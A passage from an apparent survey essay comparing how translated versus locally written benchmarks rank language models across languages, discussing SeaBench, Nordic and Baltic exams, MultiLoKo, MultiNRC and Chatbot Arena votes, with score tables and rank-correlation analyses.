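| Science questions | 33.7 / 36.9 | 35.1 / 37.8 | 35.8 / 39.4 |
| Using software tools | 23.0 / 26.7 | 43.7 / 61.3 | 44.3 / 61.8 |

Both models did best on the corrected version of every task. Qwen was ahead throughout, but its lead varied greatly with the translation. In tool use, it led by 3.7 points with Google Translate and by 17.5 after correction. A developer who saw only the Google Translate result might have thought the models were nearly equal.

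However, the native speakers' corrections don't explain all of this. GPT-4o-mini's uncorrected translation gave almost the same tool-use scores as the corrected one, so a better machine translator would have fixed most of the problem there. Correction mattered far more for precise instructions, such as a request to avoid certain words. GPT-4o-mini sometimes did not translate these properly, and the corrected version also benefited from special handling of the keywords. The scores are averages across languages, so the models' ranking could still have changed in some languages.

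The Icelandic review also supports correction. Three of its authors checked samples from tests in current use. They found no valid items among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag, and no severely flawed ones in the sample from a test that people had translated and adapted to Iceland. They didn't measure how the flaws affected models' scores, and they note that a model may still understand a very poor translation.

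Some researchers argue that machine translation needs little correction. *XIFBench* (2025), a test of instruction following, used Google Translate for five languages and found that only 0.29% of the requirements had changed. But the check relied on GPT-4o and on translating the text back into English, which can hide mistakes. For example, "kalkúnn", the Icelandic word for the bird, would come back as "turkey" and look correct even if the original meant the country. Back-translation also reveals little about whether the wording sounds natural.

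Correcting translations carefully across many languages is expensive. *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (2026) proposes using automatic quality scores to decide which translations most need human attention. For preference tests, the benefit of correction remains uncertain. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend editing translated prompts when original ones are unavailable, but their experiment did not include human-corrected prompts, so it cannot show whether editing would have restored Gemma's lead in Chinese.

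### The question stays the same

Some English prompts make little sense in another language even when translated well. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write everything in capital letters, which is impossible in Chinese. It replaces such requests and adapts cultural references, for instance by turning a story about Thanksgiving into one about Diwali for Indian users. Accuracy was 7% to 22% lower on machine-translated prompts than on the adapted ones, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of better wording from the effect of different content.

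Removing any remaining English phrasing from a prompt doesn't change its content either. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, German and Spanish speakers restated a task from memory, but someone else had chosen the task.

One of the prompts that Huang and colleagues translated into Chinese is for an advertisement based on the line "Get 40 miles per gallon on the highway". The native-speaking editor improved the style, and the result is good Chinese, but it still uses miles per gallon, while drivers in China measure fuel use in litres per 100 kilometres.

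## SeaBench and the translated MT-Bench in Southeast Asia

A test's organisers can get both local subjects and natural wording by keeping the plan of an English test and having native speakers write new questions for it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese in *SeaExam and SeaBench*. They started from MT-Bench, which has 80 open-ended English questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and roleplay. Each question has two turns, a request and a follow-up. The team also translated MT-Bench into the three languages and gave both tests to the same nine models, which allows a closer comparison than the Aya suite does.

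### New questions on an old plan

Professional linguists, all native speakers, wrote most of SeaBench's questions from scratch, using MT-Bench's categories and some of its questions as a guide. They added two categories, safety and everyday life. The everyday-life questions come unchanged from discussion groups on each country's most popular forums. SeaBench has 100 questions per language, ten in each category, and every question has a handwritten reference answer.

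One safety question in Indonesian is about JKK, Indonesia's workplace accident insurance. The user says a claim requires a letter about the accident, then asks for three realistic accidents that would not involve a hospital stay, so that the claim will be approved. In the follow-up, the user asks which accident would be easiest to prove if it never happened. A translated question about insurance fraud could test whether a model refuses to help, but not whether it knows what JKK is.

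One MT-Bench question asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii. Someone in Jakarta could reasonably ask for that, and a model could answer it well in Indonesian. But a model that knows about Hawaii could score well on a test made up of such questions without knowing anything about Lombok.

A cheaper option is to translate the question and replace Hawaii with somewhere closer. For *SEA-HELM*, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, Susanto, Hulagadri and colleagues (2025) had MT-Bench translated and localised by hand for Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil and Vietnamese. According to *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the suite now uses natively written data where possible and localised translations elsewhere. Zeng and colleagues left much of the localising to language models, with human checks. One of their Malay prompts asks for a five-day itinerary for visiting the Istana Maimoon, a palace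 in Medan, Indonesia, which is closer to Kuala Lumpur than Hawaii is but still abroad for a Malaysian user.

Susanto and colleagues criticise SeaBench as "top-down", meaning that it mainly tests facts and general local knowledge and neglects how people act in daily life. This seems a little harsh for a test that includes writing, roleplay and forum questions, but the linguists did choose the topics of 90 of the 100 questions in each language.

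### Distance from real queries

Liu and colleagues first tested whether their questions resembled what people in the region ask chatbots. They collected Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese messages from two public archives of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-1M. They removed very long conversations, kept at most five user messages per conversation, and used GPT-4o to discard anything that wasn't a question or an instruction. This left 4,658 queries, only 517 in Thai.

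They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each language, they averaged the lists for a benchmark's questions, averaged those for the real queries, and measured the straight-line distance between the two averages.

The local tests were closer to the real queries than the translated tests were, by an average of 6 units. This average includes the team's multiple-choice exam test, for which they compared the names, places and dates in the questions instead of the full text. The units have no everyday meaning, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

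The result fits the idea that local writers choose more typical subjects, but comparing averages is a crude test. If half the real queries were about cooking and half about tax, a benchmark only about restaurant tax might have nearly the same average, even though few users ask about it. The distance also reflects both wording and subject, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from subjects like Hawaii and how much from translationese. The people whose conversations are in these archives also may not be typical of Indonesians, Thais or Vietnamese.

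### A wider spread of scores

For the second test, nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered the questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10. The team calculated the standard deviation of the nine models' average scores, a measure of how far apart they are. Across the three languages, the standard deviation averaged about 1.33 points on SeaBench and 1.22 on the machine-translated MT-Bench, a difference of 8.7%. The team concluded that SeaBench distinguishes better between models.

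A wider spread of scores makes it easier to tell which model is better only if the random variation in the scores hasn't grown as much. Doubling every score, for example, would double both. Liu and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores, so it is hard to know whether SeaBench separates the models more reliably.

Even a reliable separation between models wouldn't show that the ranking is right. If GPT-4o scored answers purely by length, the models might be far apart and in a very stable order, but users would have no reason to agree with it. The spread measures discrimination, or how well the test tells models apart. Establishing validity, or whether the test measures what it is supposed to, requires outside evidence, such as the preferences of people in the region.

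The 8.7% also depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which came last overall. SeaBench's spread was 16% wider than the translated test's in Indonesian, 8% wider in Thai and 4% wider in Vietnamese. Without Mistral 7B, the average difference falls to about 4%, and the translated test has the slightly wider spread in Vietnamese.

Factors other than local content could also explain the difference. SeaBench has two extra categories, and the models did particularly badly on one of them, safety, averaging 5.02. GPT-4o also had a linguist's reference answer for every SeaBench question when marking. For the translated test, the team supplied new reference answers only for reasoning, maths and coding, all written by GPT-4o. Comparing the eight shared categories under the same marking conditions would have been more informative.

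The team also found that a model's scores varied more between languages on SeaBench, by 6.7% on average. This is weaker evidence, because each language has its own SeaBench questions, which may differ in difficulty.

### Which models changed places

The team did not report how closely the two rankings agree, but the appendix gives the scores needed to calculate the agreement. It also includes scores on a second translation of MT-Bench, made by professional linguists. The table shows each model's average across the three languages.

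| Model | Tuned for Southeast Asia | SeaBench | MT-Bench, machine-translated | MT-Bench, human-translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | No | 7.82 | 7.53 | 7.43 |
| SeaLLMs v3 7B | Yes | 6.57 | 6.34 | 6.26 |
| SEA-LION v2 8B | Yes | 6.14 | 5.17 | 5.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | No | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.46 |
| GLM-4 9B | No | 6.09 | 5.71 | 5.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 5.81 | 5.51 | 5.56 |
| Sailor 7B | Yes | 4.37 | 4.20 | 4.28 |
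| Aya 23 8B | No | 4.29 | 4.21 | 4.15 |
| Mistral 7B | No | 3.85 | 4.04 | 4.13 |

Kendall's tau between SeaBench and the machine-translated MT-Bench is 0.70, with five of the 36 pairs of models in opposite orders. Between SeaBench and the human translation, tau is 0.76 and four pairs are reversed. Both figures are tau-b because Qwen2 and GLM-4 tie on SeaBench. Between the two translations, tau is 0.94 and only Sailor and Aya 23 swap places. So in this study, replacing the questions changed the ranking more than replacing Google Translate with professional linguists.

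SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, had the results that differed most between SeaBench and the translations. It came third on SeaBench but sixth on both translations, where Qwen2, GLM-4 and Llama 3.1 overtook it. Its average was 0.9 to 1.0 points higher on SeaBench, while no other model gained as much as 0.4. It did better on SeaBench in all three languages, each with its own questions, so a few favourable questions are unlikely to explain the gain.

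Results for the other two models tuned for the region give little evidence that the translated test undervalues such models. SeaLLMs gained about as much as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and Sailor gained less. SeaLLMs overtook Qwen2 for second place, but it had trailed by only 0.04 points on the machine-translated test. (Four of the six SeaBench researchers had also worked on SeaLLMs.) In Vietnamese, GLM-4, which was not tuned for the region, came second on SeaBench and fourth on both translations.

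Gemma 2 came first on all three tests in every language, so a developer looking only for the best of these models would have chosen it with either kind of prompt. Without Gemma 2, the developer would have chosen SeaLLMs based on SeaBench but Qwen2 based on the translated tests.

Some of the reordering may be chance. Apart from the Sailor and Aya swap, every reversal involves the five models in the middle, whose SeaBench averages are within 0.8 points of one another, so a second set of local questions might reorder them too. The researchers say they are preparing more questions, which they intend to keep private. Running the same models on those would show how stable the SeaBench ranking is.

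It is also unclear which ranking people in the region would agree with, because all the rankings are based on GPT-4o's scores. One linguist per language compared pairs of SeaBench answers without knowing which models had written them, and each cast 600 votes. But the team used these votes only to check how often GPT-4o and five other model judges agreed with the linguists, and collected none on the translated questions. The 1,800 votes amount to about 50 for each pair of models, enough for at least a rough human ranking on the local questions. Similar votes on the translated questions would show whether SEA-LION's rise depends on the judge.

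### Later comparisons

*WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) provides another comparison, in Thai. Native speakers wrote questions and tasks based on articles from Thai websites about law, medicine, finance and retail. The researchers trained versions of three base models and tested them on these questions and tasks and on a Thai translation of MT-Bench.

Six of the versions had been trained only on translated instructions, so their training did not obviously favor either test. On the local test, GPT-4.1 scored their brainstorming, creative writing and summaries for fluency. Those scores and the MT-Bench averages rank four of the 15 pairs of versions in opposite orders. For example, a version of Gemma 2 9B beat a version of Llama 3.1 8B 4.10 to 3.04 on MT-Bench but lost 1.85 to 3.10 on the local tasks.

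The researchers then added their own Thai-written examples to that Gemma model's training data. Its fluency score on the local tasks rose from 1.85 to 4.87, while its MT-Bench score fell from 4.10 to 3.86. A developer relying on MT-Bench might have concluded that the Thai examples had made the model worse. However, the local test gave the model an advantage because its questions came from the same project as the added training examples. The two tests also cover different tasks, and GPT-4.1's scores agreed only weakly with Thai annotators' rankings, so the reversals are not good evidence of what Thai users prefer.

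In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) compared translated and local prompts in seven Southeast Asian languages, but their purpose was to test how well models tell harmful prompts from safe ones. Annotators edited Google translations of English prompts, and native speakers wrote each prompt about local culture in both English and their own language.

The order of the models sometimes changed here too. In the Southeast Asian languages, Qwen3Guard 8B beat Gemma 3 27B by 90.6 to 87.5 on the translated prompts but lost by 95.3 to 97.0 on the local ones. On average, though, models scored 5.7 points lower than in English on the translated prompts and 6.1 points lower on the local ones. If translationese were the main reason models do worse in these languages, the drop should have been smaller on the local prompts. But the writers produced each local prompt in two languages,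 so they may have done some translating themselves.

Neither study asked people in the region which model they preferred on both local and translated prompts. *IndoPref* (Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) collected human judgments on 522 Indonesian prompts, some written from scratch and others adapted from educational materials, websites and articles. Two groups of native speakers rated five models' answers to each prompt for relevance and fluency and picked the best one. *IndoPref* used these judgments to test how well other models predict human preferences. It included no translated prompts, so the annotators' choices can't show whether the five models would have ranked differently on an Indonesian version of MT-Bench.

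## Local exams and translated exams

An exam with an answer key needs no raters. A script marks local and translated tests in the same way, so differences between raters or criteria can't explain a change in how the models rank. Marking is also cheap enough for researchers to compare dozens of models on thousands of questions. The best-controlled comparisons of local and translated questions therefore come from exams.

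Exams measure what a model knows, however, and people may prefer a model for other reasons. Besides SeaBench, Liu and colleagues built SeaExam, a set of 5,451 multiple-choice questions from school exams in Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam, and tested the same nine models on it. SEA-LION, third on SeaBench, came sixth on SeaExam, as it had on the machine-translated MT-Bench. Knowledge of local school subjects therefore probably doesn't explain its good result on SeaBench. Across all nine models, the SeaExam ranking reversed two of 36 pairs compared with the MT-Bench ranking and three compared with the SeaBench ranking, a difference too small to mean much.

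Researchers usually compare local exams with translations of MMLU, a collection of about 14,000 English multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school algebra to American law. Liu and colleagues found that nine models' scores were 9.3% further apart on SeaExam than on translated MMLU, though not in Indonesian. As with SeaBench, a wider spread doesn't show which ranking is right.

### Seven local tests against translated MMLU

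In 2026, Thellmann and colleagues published a much larger comparison. They paired seven local tests in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian with about 2,800 MMLU questions that DeepL, a commercial service, had translated into the same language. They ran 29 models, from 0.4 to 123 billion parameters, on every test.

| Local test | Content | Questions | Culturally sensitive | Tau with translated MMLU | Same models in top five | Same models in top three |
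|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | University entrance and medical licensing exams | 545 | 14% | 0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian) | School exams | 1,614 | 45% | 0.88 | 5 | 2 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | Academic and professional exams | 534 | 69% | 0.87 | 5 | 1 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian) | Quizzes from the public broadcaster | 3,600 | 86% | 0.85 | 4 | 1 |
| Danish Citizen Test | Citizenship and residence exams | 668 | 95% | 0.82 | 3 | 1 |
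| INCLUDE (Estonian) | Academic and professional exams | 224 | 17% | 0.72 | 3 | 2 |
| SwedishFacts | People and events in Sweden | 1,292 | 98% | 0.51 | 3 | 1 |

A tau of 0.89 means that about 5% of model pairs (22 of 406) change order, while a tau of 0.51 means that about 25% (100 pairs) do. Both results are for Swedish, with the same translated questions and the same models, so neither the language nor the translator can explain the difference.

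The share of culturally sensitive questions predicts agreement poorly. Almost every question in the Danish test is sensitive, yet its tau is higher than that of the Estonian INCLUDE test, where only 17% are. The Estonian test has just 224 questions, so chance moves each model's score by several points. The larger set of Estonian school exams gave a tau of 0.88, even though 30% of its questions test Estonian as a second language, which MMLU doesn't cover. The researchers suspect that the small number of questions lowered the agreement but didn't test this, which they could have done by repeatedly drawing 224 random questions from the school exams and checking how far tau fell. The shares of sensitive questions may be a little high, because GPT-5.2 labelled the questions and tended to call neutral ones sensitive. It matched the majority of three native-speaking annotators on 91% of a sample.

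Skolprov overlaps much more with MMLU, because most of its questions cover subjects that differ little between Sweden and the United States. Of Skolprov's 545 questions, 340 come from licensing exams for doctors, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and another 125 are about maths and physics.

The rankings agree less well at the top. The same five models lead on Skolprov and Swedish MMLU, but only one model is in the top three on both, the smallest overlap possible when the top five are the same. A developer could have used the translated exam to shortlist models, but not to choose the best one.

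The wide range of model sizes also pushes tau up. The researchers sorted the models into four size classes of seven or eight, and 315 of the 406 pairs match models from different classes. If both tests always ranked the model from the larger class higher, but agreed on only half the pairs within a class, as expected by chance, tau would still be about 0.78. Real models don't follow size so strictly, but a tau of 0.82 is weak evidence that a translated test can separate two models of similar size, and developers often have to choose between such models.

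### What the translated score adds

Thellmann and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking whether the translated score says anything about the local score that a model's size and its general ability in the language don't. They fitted this equation to the 29 models for each pair of tests:

local score = a + b × log(size) + c × reading score + d × translated MMLU score

The reading score comes from Belebele in the same language. They fitted the equation without the last term and then with it, to measure how much more of the variation in local scores the term explained. The translated exam adds information if the models that score higher than expected on it also score higher than expected on the local exam.

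On Skolprov, size and reading explained 86% of the variation, and adding the translated score raised this to 98%. On the Estonian school exams, adding it raised the share from 95% to 98%. On SwedishFacts, the share rose from 35% to 39%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

With only 29 models, a few related ones can produce a result like this, so the team repeated each analysis 17 times, leaving out one model family each time, and also redrew the sample of models at random 5,000 times. Four results held up every time, and the team calls them robust: Skolprov, the Estonian school exams, the Lithuanian INCLUDE test and the Norwegian quiz. Two were marginal. The Danish result lost significance without the Cohere, Llama or Qwen models, and the Estonian INCLUDE result lost it without Qwen. SwedishFacts, the one null result, was not significant in any of the 17 repeats.

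For Danish civics, size and reading already explained 95% of the variation, so translated MMLU had little left to add. Its marginal result there therefore doesn't mean that it ranks models badly for Danish civics.

The team also checked whether the translated score adds information beyond a model's score on the English original. When they added English MMLU to the equation, the translated version still improved the prediction on every test except SwedishFacts.

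The control for language ability has a weakness, because Belebele is itself a translated test. If some models handle translated wording unusually well, that skill will raise their Belebele scores and show up in the equation as reading ability. A reading test originally written in each language would be a cleaner control.

### Why SwedishFacts is different

Unlike the other six tests, SwedishFacts consists almost entirely of questions that need knowledge of Sweden, and the models write their answers instead of choosing them. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which difference lowered the agreement.

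The Danish and Norwegian results suggest that local content is only part of the explanation, since those tests are also mostly local and still have taus above 0.8. A citizenship exam covers institutions and history that textbooks and official websites explain at length, while SwedishFacts asks about particular people and events, which probably appear less often in models' training text.

The answer format may also affect the scores. Size and reading explained only 35% of the variation on SwedishFacts, against at least 82% on every other test, so something else separated the models. That may be rare knowledge or the way they phrase their answers. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had this problem with phrasing in *MultiLoKo*, where short written answers had to match a key exactly. Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.7% in its basic version and 2.5% in the version tuned to follow instructions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet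 scored under 5% on English questions because it didn't answer in the required form. Such failures can change a ranking without reflecting what the models know.

SwedishFacts has 28 questions that need no Swedish knowledge. Their tau with the neutral MMLU questions was 0.50, about the same as for the local questions. That fits the idea that the format is the cause, but 28 questions are too few to rely on. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts or an open-ended version of Skolprov would be a better test.

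### Flawed questions on both sides

A translated exam can rank models sensibly even if many of its questions are bad, as long as the errors hurt all the models about equally. Ingimundarson and colleagues checked 28 questions from a machine-translated Icelandic MMLU and judged fewer than 10% to be valid, though the sample was small and the three linguists often disagreed. The Norwegian MMLU in the Nordic and Baltic study comes from the same collection, yet its model ranking agreed well with that of the Norwegian quiz (tau = 0.85). The Norwegian translation may be much better than the Icelandic one, but the high tau doesn't guarantee that.

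The Icelandic team accepts that a test might distinguish well between models even if a fifth of its questions are severely flawed. But they object to such tests because developers also use them to guide training, and may reward models for handling unnatural Icelandic. Some questions also have little to do with Iceland, such as one about why Nevada gets so little rain. Adapting questions automatically introduces other errors. In one science test, a translation system replacing foreign names changed Louis Pasteur to "Louis Guðmundsson", which removed the clue to the answer.

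Local material can also be flawed. One Icelandic grammar test uses transcripts of parliamentary speeches and treats the original sentences as correct, including one interrupted by the note "Speaker rings", which marks the end of a member's time. A set of questions written by Icelanders pairs a question about the capital of Bolivia with an answer about Kim Jong Un. The set was built for another purpose and later turned into a benchmark by others. Errors like these make a local test's ranking less reliable, which lowers tau even if the translated test is sound.

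### Culturally sensitive questions within MMLU

For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025), 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of MMLU's English questions, 50 from each subject. They labelled 28% as culturally sensitive because answering them requires cultural, regional or dialect knowledge. One asks about voting behaviour in the United States, and another about the costs of a "Mom & Pop" business.

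The researchers then ranked 14 models in 42 languages on the sensitive questions and on the neutral ones, and compared each ranking with the one for the whole sample. They report average shifts of 7.3 positions on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the neutral ones, and conclude that rankings depend on which kind a test contains. Thellmann and colleagues used the same labels but found nearly the same rankings on sensitive and neutral questions, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.94 in their five languages and 0.91 in English.

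The two findings are closer than they sound. The shift of 7.3 positions is the total for all 14 models, or about half a place per model. In English and the 15 languages with human translations, no model moves more than three places. Swapping two neighbours adds two positions to the total, so 7.3 positions correspond to between four and seven reversed pairs out of 91, or a tau of roughly 0.84 to 0.92.

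The studies' designs can explain much of the remaining difference. Singh and colleagues compared each group of questions with the full sample, which is 72% neutral, so the ranking on the neutral questions was bound to look more stable. Their sensitive group is also much smaller, which makes its ranking noisier. Thellmann and colleagues used equal numbers of each kind of question. They also included many very small models, which are easy to rank below large ones on any questions.

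The sensitive questions also differ in subject. Science, technology and maths make up a third of the annotated sample but only 3% of the sensitive questions, most of which come from the humanities and social sciences. The two Qwen models usually scored lower on the sensitive questions, including in English, where translation plays no part. A model that is relatively strong in maths would also score lower on them, regardless of its knowledge of other cultures.

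Neither study of MMLU's sensitive questions tests knowledge of the place where people speak the test's language. Of the questions tied to a region, 85% concern North America or Europe, and about three-quarters of those tied to Western culture concern the United States. Even in Danish MMLU, a question about American voters counts as sensitive. A model could know nothing about Denmark and do equally well on the sensitive questions and the others, so the stable ranking within translated MMLU doesn't show that the ranking would stay the same if the test added questions about Denmark.

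### Local questions in 31 languages

Hupkes and Bogoychev, of Meta, matched local and translated questions more closely. Annotators took the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages and removed those on globally familiar topics such as YouTube. Native speakers then wrote 500 short-answer questions per language based on the remaining pages. Translators put the English questions into the other 30 languages, and the questions from those languages into English. In Swedish, for example, a model can answer local questions and translated American ones written in the same way and requiring the same kind of answer. The Nordic and Baltic study did not control for how questions were written or what kind of answer they required.

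Depending on the language, GPT-4o scored between 22 points lower and 14 points higher on the local questions than on the translated ones. The languages also ranked in a different order, so a developer looking for a model's weakest languages would get different answers from the two sets.

The ranking of the 11 models by average score across languages stayed the same. The differences in individual languages largely cancelled out, and GPT-4o's two averages are within half a point of each other. The models' scores were also far apart, ranging from 2.5% to 34.4% on the local questions. But the top three were within half a point of one another, so they kept their order partly by luck.

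Hupkes and Bogoychev conclude that translated questions are reasonable for comparing models on average but not for judging a particular language. This conclusion is sensible but offers little help to a developer launching in one country. If one model's score can move by 20 points in a language while another's moves less, the two may well swap ranks in that language without affecting the average.

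Replacing the human translations with machine translations changed the ranking less. Three pairs of neighbouring models swapped places, but the models in each pair had not been clearly separated before.

### Putting local questions into English

Translating local questions into English changes their language but keeps their content. In the same test, most models did better on questions in the original language, Gemini 2.0 Flash by about six points and GPT-4o by about three. Of the questions they got right in at least one of the two languages, even the best models got fewer than half right in both.

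Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, found a different pattern for harder questions in *MultiNRC*, by Fabbri, Mares and colleagues. Native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese wrote 1,055 questions that require several steps of reasoning. One Spanish question involves finding flight dates to Cancún that include Candlemas and two full weekends. A French maths problem is about buying a house under the *viager* system, in which the buyer pays the elderly owner a monthly sum for life. Translators put the cultural and maths questions into English, keeping each question's logic rather than its exact words. The table shows how much the average score of 14 models changed, in percentage points.

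| Original language | Maths questions | Cultural questions |
|---|---|---|
| French | +1.0 | −5.0 |
| Spanish | +19.1 | +3.5 |
| Chinese | +12.5 | +1.4 |

Maths scores rose by about 10 points on average, almost entirely because of gains in Spanish and Chinese, while cultural scores hardly changed. The researchers think the models find the facts needed for a maths problem more easily in English. In one case, OpenAI's o3 got the value of a coin wrong in French but right in English. The cultural questions need more obscure facts, which the models may not have learned in any language.

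The translation may also have made some problems easier. One Spanish question is about a fridge in Tijuana that costs "20 milagritos", a slang term for money. If the translator writes the amount in plain English, the model no longer has to work out what the word means.

The team's question filter probably inflated the gain as well. It kept a question only if at least three of five leading models failed it in the original language. Models fail some questions by chance and would get a few of them right on a second try, in any language. However, the cultural questions went through the same filter and gained almost nothing, so chance can't explain most of the improvement in maths.

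English also changed which models did best. On the 106 Spanish maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 41.5%, and a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 came tenth with 13.2%. On the English versions, R1 came first with 46.2%, and Gemini scored 42.4%. In the published scores, 26 of the 91 pairs of models changed order, for a tau of about 0.41. Many of these models are too close to separate with 106 questions, but R1's gain of 33 points is far larger than chance would produce. The subject matter was the same in both languages, so an English version of a local test is not a safe substitute for the original when choosing a model.

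*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,610 questions in 14 languages about everyday situations that require local knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 44.5% correctly in the original languages and 36.4% in English translation. The researchers suggest that translation removed hints about where the user was. But Gemini could also search the web in this experiment, and a search in Vietnamese may turn up more useful pages about Vietnam. The researchers report the comparison for only one model, so it doesn't show whether translation changes how models rank.

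### A harder test or a weaker model

Local exams use different questions for each language, so a low score may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model. On SeaExam, Gemma 2 9B scored 58.5% in Indonesian, 60.4% in Thai and 68.4% in Vietnamese, but the three sets cover different subjects. The Indonesian set has no social science questions, and humanities make up about a third of the Thai set but only 3% of the Vietnamese set. The higher Vietnamese score may reflect either the model's ability in Vietnamese or its ability in the subjects tested.

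Using the same procedure to write questions in every language doesn't make them equally hard. In the Wikipedia-based test, models' average score was second highest in Tagalog, above many languages with far more text online. Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the Tagalog writers asked easier questions.

They tried to separate the two explanations by asking all the local questions in English. Bengali rose from 26th place to fourth, and Hindi from 14th to fifth, which suggests the models struggle with these languages more than with the questions. Russian fell from seventh to 21st. The method isn't conclusive, because a model may have learned a fact about Bengal only from Bengali text. It would then fail the English version too, and the question would look harder than it is.

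Lin and colleagues found that the order of the languages varied considerably between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, was close to the best models in Bengali but far behind them in Arabic and Chinese. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this by themselves, because every model should do relatively well in a language whose questions are easier.

The problem mostly disappears when a developer compares two models in one language, since both answer the same questions. The exception is a test whose makers selected questions that particular models got wrong. Fabbri and colleagues used five models as a filter and kept only questions that most of them had failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage on the finished test. A model released a month later may rank higher without being any better.

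## Benchmark scores and votes from speakers of the language

A developer launching a chatbot mostly wants to know which model people would rather use. If local exams predicted this better than translated exams, that would be a strong argument for writing local ones. Testing this takes many human judgments in each language, which researchers often get from Chatbot Arena.

### Votes by language

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, lets anyone compare two unnamed models on their own prompts. Besides an overall ranking, the site has rankings for particular languages, each computed only from conversations in that language.

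When speakers vote, the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, and nobody translates anything or sets criteria. Someone in Kolkata who asks about her own payslip knows what she wanted to find out but probably doesn't know the right answer, so a confident wrong answer could win her vote. Scoring against an exam's answer key would reveal the mistake, so the exam scores aren't always wrong when they disagree with the votes.

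Votes are also scarce outside the largest languages. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) describes a sample of about 23,000 Arena prompts. English accounted for 58% of them, while Portuguese had 285 prompts, Czech 217 and Italian 175.

Small samples make it hard to tell how much rankings differ between languages. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split about 109,000 Arena votes on 52 models by language and language family. The five models that led overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places within the families. Grok-4, one of the five, came last in the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. But much of this movement could be chance, because the researchers ranked models in any group with at least 50 votes, which can mean as few as about two comparisons per model. They also tested each ranking on the same votes they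 had used to compute it.

### Thirty models and nine tests

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, made the best-known comparison of test scores with Arena votes. It covers 30 models, eight translated tests in up to five languages, and one native Chinese test, CMMLU, which uses questions from real exams in China. The number in the title refers to the paper's broader survey of 2,024 papers, which found that 61% of the benchmarks were not translations.

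The team measured agreement with Spearman's correlation. Like Kendall's tau, it runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on how many places each model moves:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. With 30 models, the correlation is 1 minus the sum of squared differences divided by 4,495. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matched the Arena ranking in the same language.

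| Test | Translated by | Chinese | French | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school maths) | People | 0.855 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.798 | 0.711 |
| ARC (science questions) | Machine | 0.818 | 0.735 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.803 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | Machine | – | 0.684 | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.811 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | Not translated | 0.682 | – | – | – | – |
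| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Machine | 0.547 | 0.613 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.773 |
| Global-MMLU (exams) | People | 0.487 | 0.422 | 0.395 | 0.349 | 0.331 |
| MMLU (exams) | Machine | 0.473 | 0.398 | 0.371 | 0.345 | 0.303 |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | People | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.410 | 0.483 | 0.588 |
| XQuAD (questions about a passage) | People | 0.110 | – | 0.301 | 0.225 | 0.154 |

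In Chinese, scores on the native exam matched the votes better (0.682) than scores on either translation of MMLU (0.473 and 0.487). Wu and colleagues conclude that local benchmarks are crucial.

However, the two best predictors of Chinese votes, MGSM and ARC, were both translated. They beat CMMLU, although ARC was translated by machine and covers school science. A test's content seems to have mattered more than its origin. The researchers suggest that reasoning depends less on language and loses less in translation. Another possibility is that maths and science questions measure general ability, which helps with most Arena requests. In the team's sample of prompts from Arena and another chatbot archive, writing tasks made up 30% to 45% in every language, usually followed by common-sense reasoning and programming.

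Human translation did not guarantee a good match with speakers' votes. XNLI and XQuAD, both translated by people, were among the worst predictors. Global-MMLU matched the votes slightly better than machine-translated MMLU in all five languages, which the team takes as evidence that careful translation helps. But the difference in Chinese is only 0.014, which is how much the match would improve if a single model moved from eight places off to its correct place.

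### How far the Chinese result goes

With only 30 models, these correlations are imprecise. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.42 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.13 to 0.72 for machine-translated MMLU. The true correlations could still differ despite this overlap, because both estimates use the same models and votes. Checking for a difference would require a paired test, and the team doesn't report one.

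The choice of models may also have raised CMMLU's correlation with the votes. Four of the 30 are Qwen models from Alibaba, the researchers' own company, and no other Chinese developer is represented. All four rank higher with Chinese voters than with French ones. Qwen1.5 7B, for example, is 9th in Chinese and 18th in French. If these models also did well on CMMLU, they would have increased the correlation.

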